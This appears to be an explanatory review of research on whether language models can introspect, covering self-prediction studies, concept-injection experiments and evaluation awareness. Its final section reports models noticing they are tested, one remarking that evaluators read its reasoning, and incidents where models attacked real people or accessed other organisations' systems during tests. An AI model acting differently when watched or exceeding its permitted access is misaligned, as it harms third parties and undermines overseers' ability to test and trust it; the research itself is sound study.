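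They also repeated the experiment with four newer models from OpenAI and Google, asking for factual, neutral or crazy sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game). The models nearly always said their temperature was high after writing a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, regardless of the actual temperature. When they judged sentences written at clearly high or low temperatures, they were no more accurate than chance, and no better with their own sentences than with other models'. For these models, then, even the causal link that Comșa and Shanahan described was too weak to produce reliable reports.

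Song and colleagues propose that a system introspects only if its way of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. This is a version of what philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback*, a 2026 paper on whether models can control their own activations, illustrates privileged access with hunger, which people can usually recognise in themselves without the evidence others would need.

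The comparison with outsiders is a good way to find out whether a report could have come from the text alone. As a definition of introspection, though, it oddly implies that a robot's low-battery warning would stop being introspective if someone invented a cheaper and more reliable voltmeter, even though the robot hadn't changed and the warning was still an accurate report about its battery. A model can therefore represent itself correctly without privileged access, which matters most to someone deciding whether asking a model is better than examining it from outside.

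### Models predicting their own behaviour

*Looking Inward* (2024), an early study by Binder and colleagues, tested whether models can predict their own behaviour better than other models can. The researchers trained models to predict features of their own responses, such as the second character of their answer to a given question. They then trained other models on the same facts about the first models' behaviour. The first models still predicted themselves better, which suggests that they were using information the training examples did not contain.

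The advantage was small and limited to short answers. The models did not reliably beat a simple guess on questions about longer answers, and they had no advantage in predicting whether a user's hints would sway them. Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may have simulated their own answers. Suppose a woman is asked for the second letter of the answer she would give if asked for the capital of Peru. She can think of "Lima" and report "i". Her prediction depends on the same memory that would produce the answer, but she does not need to know how her memory works.

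Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a model may predict itself better than another model predicts it simply because the two models work differently. A fairer comparison is with a very similar model, such as one with the same design and training but different random starting weights.

They tested 21 open-weight models, with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, on pairs of sentences of which only one was grammatical. A model's preference for the first sentence, S₁, over the second, S₂, is

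D = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P is the probability that the model assigns to a sentence. The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English, and calculated a second score, M, from how strongly it favoured each answer. If a model consults its own probabilities when it answers, its M should match its own D more closely than it matches its near-twin's.

The models did well by both measures, but the correlation between M and D was never above 0.25, even within a single model. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. Song, Mahowald and Hu got the same result when they asked the models which of two words better continued a text, including when the text was a nonsense sentence or a random string of words and there was no right answer to make the models agree. All 21 models date from 2024, and the researchers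 allow that larger or closed models might do better. But a model can evidently have good grammar and answer questions about grammar well without using the first ability to do the second.

### Describing habits learned in training

A model might also be able to describe its lasting habits. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in particular ways, such as writing code with security flaws. The models could then describe these habits in sentences such as "The code I write is insecure".

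Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest a simpler explanation. The original training text may already have linked such code with descriptions of it as insecure. Training a model to write the code could then have made it more likely to produce the description, without the model detecting anything about itself.

Another 2025 experiment, by Plunkett and colleagues, is harder to explain this way. According to Singh and colleagues, the experimenters trained models to make decisions by giving several features different, randomly generated weights. For example, a model choosing a flat might learn to count quietness three times as heavily as size. The models could not have found these weights in earlier text, yet they reported them accurately. Plunkett and colleagues note that the models may have stored this information during training, and need not have observed their own decisions as they made them. Similarly,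 people can know that they are impatient without noticing it when they act impatiently.

### Inserting a concept into the activations

To test whether a model can report its current processing, researchers need to know what that processing contains. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, Lindsey (2026) met this requirement by putting a known concept into the model's activations.

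To get a pattern for "bread", for example, he recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations after the same request with other words in place of "bread". He then told the model that researchers might insert a thought into its network, asked whether it noticed one, and added a multiple of the pattern to its activations as it answered. The prompt was the same whether or not he inserted anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported noticing a thought before it mentioned the concept, and then named the concept correctly. This excluded cases where it wrote about bread first and inferred from its own words that a thought had been inserted.

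Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey inserted the pattern about two thirds of the way through the network at the most effective strength. In 100 trials without an inserted pattern, it never reported one. Inserting the same patterns did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to say yes cannot explain the result.

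These rates mean that the model's "yes" is much more informative than its "no". Suppose a researcher inserts a concept in half of 200 trials. The model would correctly report about 20 of the 100 insertions and raise no false alarms. If it answered "no" in the other 180 trials, it would be right in only 100 of them, or 56%. Even when the model correctly reports an insertion, it may invent other details in its answer. In one trial it described an inserted pattern as "overly intense", which the experiment could not confirm.

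Lindsey could also make the model misrepresent its own past. He inserted the word "bread" into its reply where the word made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. But if he had also inserted the pattern for bread into its earlier activations, the model tended to say that it had intended the word. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations and not only on the text, although Lindsey had planted the intention it reported.

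### Later experiments with open models

Several groups repeated and extended the experiment in 2026 with open-weight models, whose activations anyone can examine. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) traced how Google's Gemma 3 produces its answer. Some features in the model's later layers promote the answer "no" by default. Inserting a concept activates features in earlier layers that suppress these, so the model can answer "yes". Naming the concept depends on largely different parts of the network.

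Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma reported an insertion about 42% of the time when nobody had inserted anything, and about as often when someone had. Another model, OLMo, could tell the two cases apart only after developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. But training can also hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed a pattern that leads Gemma to refuse requests, Gemma detected far more insertions, and false alarms rose only modestly.

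In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues found an even larger effect in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model normally denied that anyone had inserted a concept, although its middle layers contained clear signs of the insertion, which faded in the last layers. After the researchers gave it a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, it detected 39.9% of insertions instead of 0.3%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its answers about which of nine concepts had been inserted also became more informative, rising from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, though perfect identification would have given about 3.2 bits (log₂9). A model's denial may therefore reflect what it has learned to say about AI more than the state of its network.

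In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked for a more specific report. They inserted a concept at one of ten places in a text and asked the model to identify the place or answer "none". A model guessing among the ten places would be right 10% of the time. The table compares their average results with those of the other studies.

| Study and model | Correct reports after an insertion | False alarms |
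|---|---|---|
| Lindsey: Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20% noticed and named | 0 of 100 trials |
| Macar and colleagues: Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% noticed | 0% |
| Macar and colleagues: the same model without the refusal pattern | 63.8% noticed | 7.3% |
| Zou and colleagues: Gemma 3 12B | 66% located | 12% |
| Zou and colleagues: Qwen3 4B | 54% located | 11% |
| Zou and colleagues: Llama 3.1 8B | 44% located | 37% |

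Zou and colleagues used only the concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so their figures would probably be lower for concepts in general. In each model, they also found one or two components, which they call router heads, that help select the place to report. When they made these components attend to a different place, the models most often reported that place instead. This is good evidence that the reports depend on a particular process inside the network.

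### Whether the model detects an insertion or an oddity

The experiments leave open what the model's internal state is about. It could represent that someone has altered the model's activations, or just that something is unusual. Both were true in every trial with an insertion and false in every other trial, so a detector for either would have done equally well. Similarly, in a pond where every small dark thing is a fly, a frog would do equally well with a detector for flies or for small dark things.

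Singh and colleagues tested whether models could distinguish interference with their activations from interference with their text. They added trials in which they changed only the text, for example by telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported that someone had inserted a thought in these trials too. Even when the researchers offered "someone manipulated the text" as a third answer, the models could not reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

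In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that the large open models they tested could often detect that something was wrong but couldn't identify the concept, and then made one up.

Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection if the anomaly is inside the network and the report depends on it. They are right that this is a form of access to an internal state, but the state's content is probably closer to "this does not fit" than to "someone inserted a thought". Developers do not normally insert concepts during training, so training could not have selected a state for detecting insertions, though it could have selected one for detecting when something does not fit the context. On theories that tie content to function, such a state could also be correct in Singh's trials, and the mistake would be in the model's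 description of the oddity as an inserted thought.

Singh and colleagues also require that a model represent its own states as states, not merely respond to them. They would not count a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size as introspection, even if it were very reliable. This standard is reasonable for introspection in the full human sense, but a self-representation can be simpler, as the robot's low-battery warning shows. The formal limits on self-description do not explain the models' failures, since reporting whether an insertion took place requires only one bit.

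### Whether a model knows that it is being tested

A model can often represent its situation more easily than its processing, because the text contains clues about the situation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. In 96% of runs of one of the institute's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem, that the evaluator was reading that text.

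A model can consider that it is being tested without believing it, and can believe it correctly without knowing it. A model that suspected a test in every conversation would be right in every test, so we need to compare how often it suspects one in tests and in ordinary use. Suppose that half of a model's conversations are tests, and that it thinks it is being tested in 96% of those. If it also thinks so in 90% of ordinary conversations, it is right only 52% of the times it thinks so. If it thinks so in only 4% of ordinary conversations, it is right 96% of the time. AISI's figure covers only tests, so we can't use it to tell these cases apart.

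Anthropic uses a stricter measure, which the blogger cheema describes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). An investigator examines the model's internal activity, and a judge decides whether the model treated the situation as a test in a way that shaped one of its choices. Mythos 5.2 met this standard in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural tests, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. This measure comes closer to showing that the model uses a representation of being tested, but it also doesn't show how often this happens outside tests. cheema adds that Anthropic published little about whether evaluation awareness made the model behave better or worse.

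In July 2026, during an AISI test of its hacking abilities, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that the people were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. In the original incident, it correctly believed that it was in a test but wrongly inferred that the people weren't real. The model's answers to direct questions were also a poor guide to what it would do, because it often attacked in situations where, if asked, it said that doing so would harm real people.

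A model can also have a good reason for a false belief about its situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A set-up mistake had left it connected to the open internet, and it gained access to other organisations' systems. Claude's instructions gave it a reason to believe that these systems were simulated, although evidence of a live connection could have given it a reason to doubt this.

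A model's belief that it is being tested would be knowledge if it were true and rested on clues that reliably distinguish tests from ordinary use. Researchers could check this by giving the model the same task in both settings and changing one clue at a time, such as an invented company name or an implausibly convenient password. If the belief depended on features that tests and real work share, the model would be guessing, even if it was often right. If a test matched real work in everything the model could read, no model could know which it was in. It would be in the same position as the robot's network when an engineer plays back old sensor readings in a laboratory. At best, it could estimate how often such conversations are tests.
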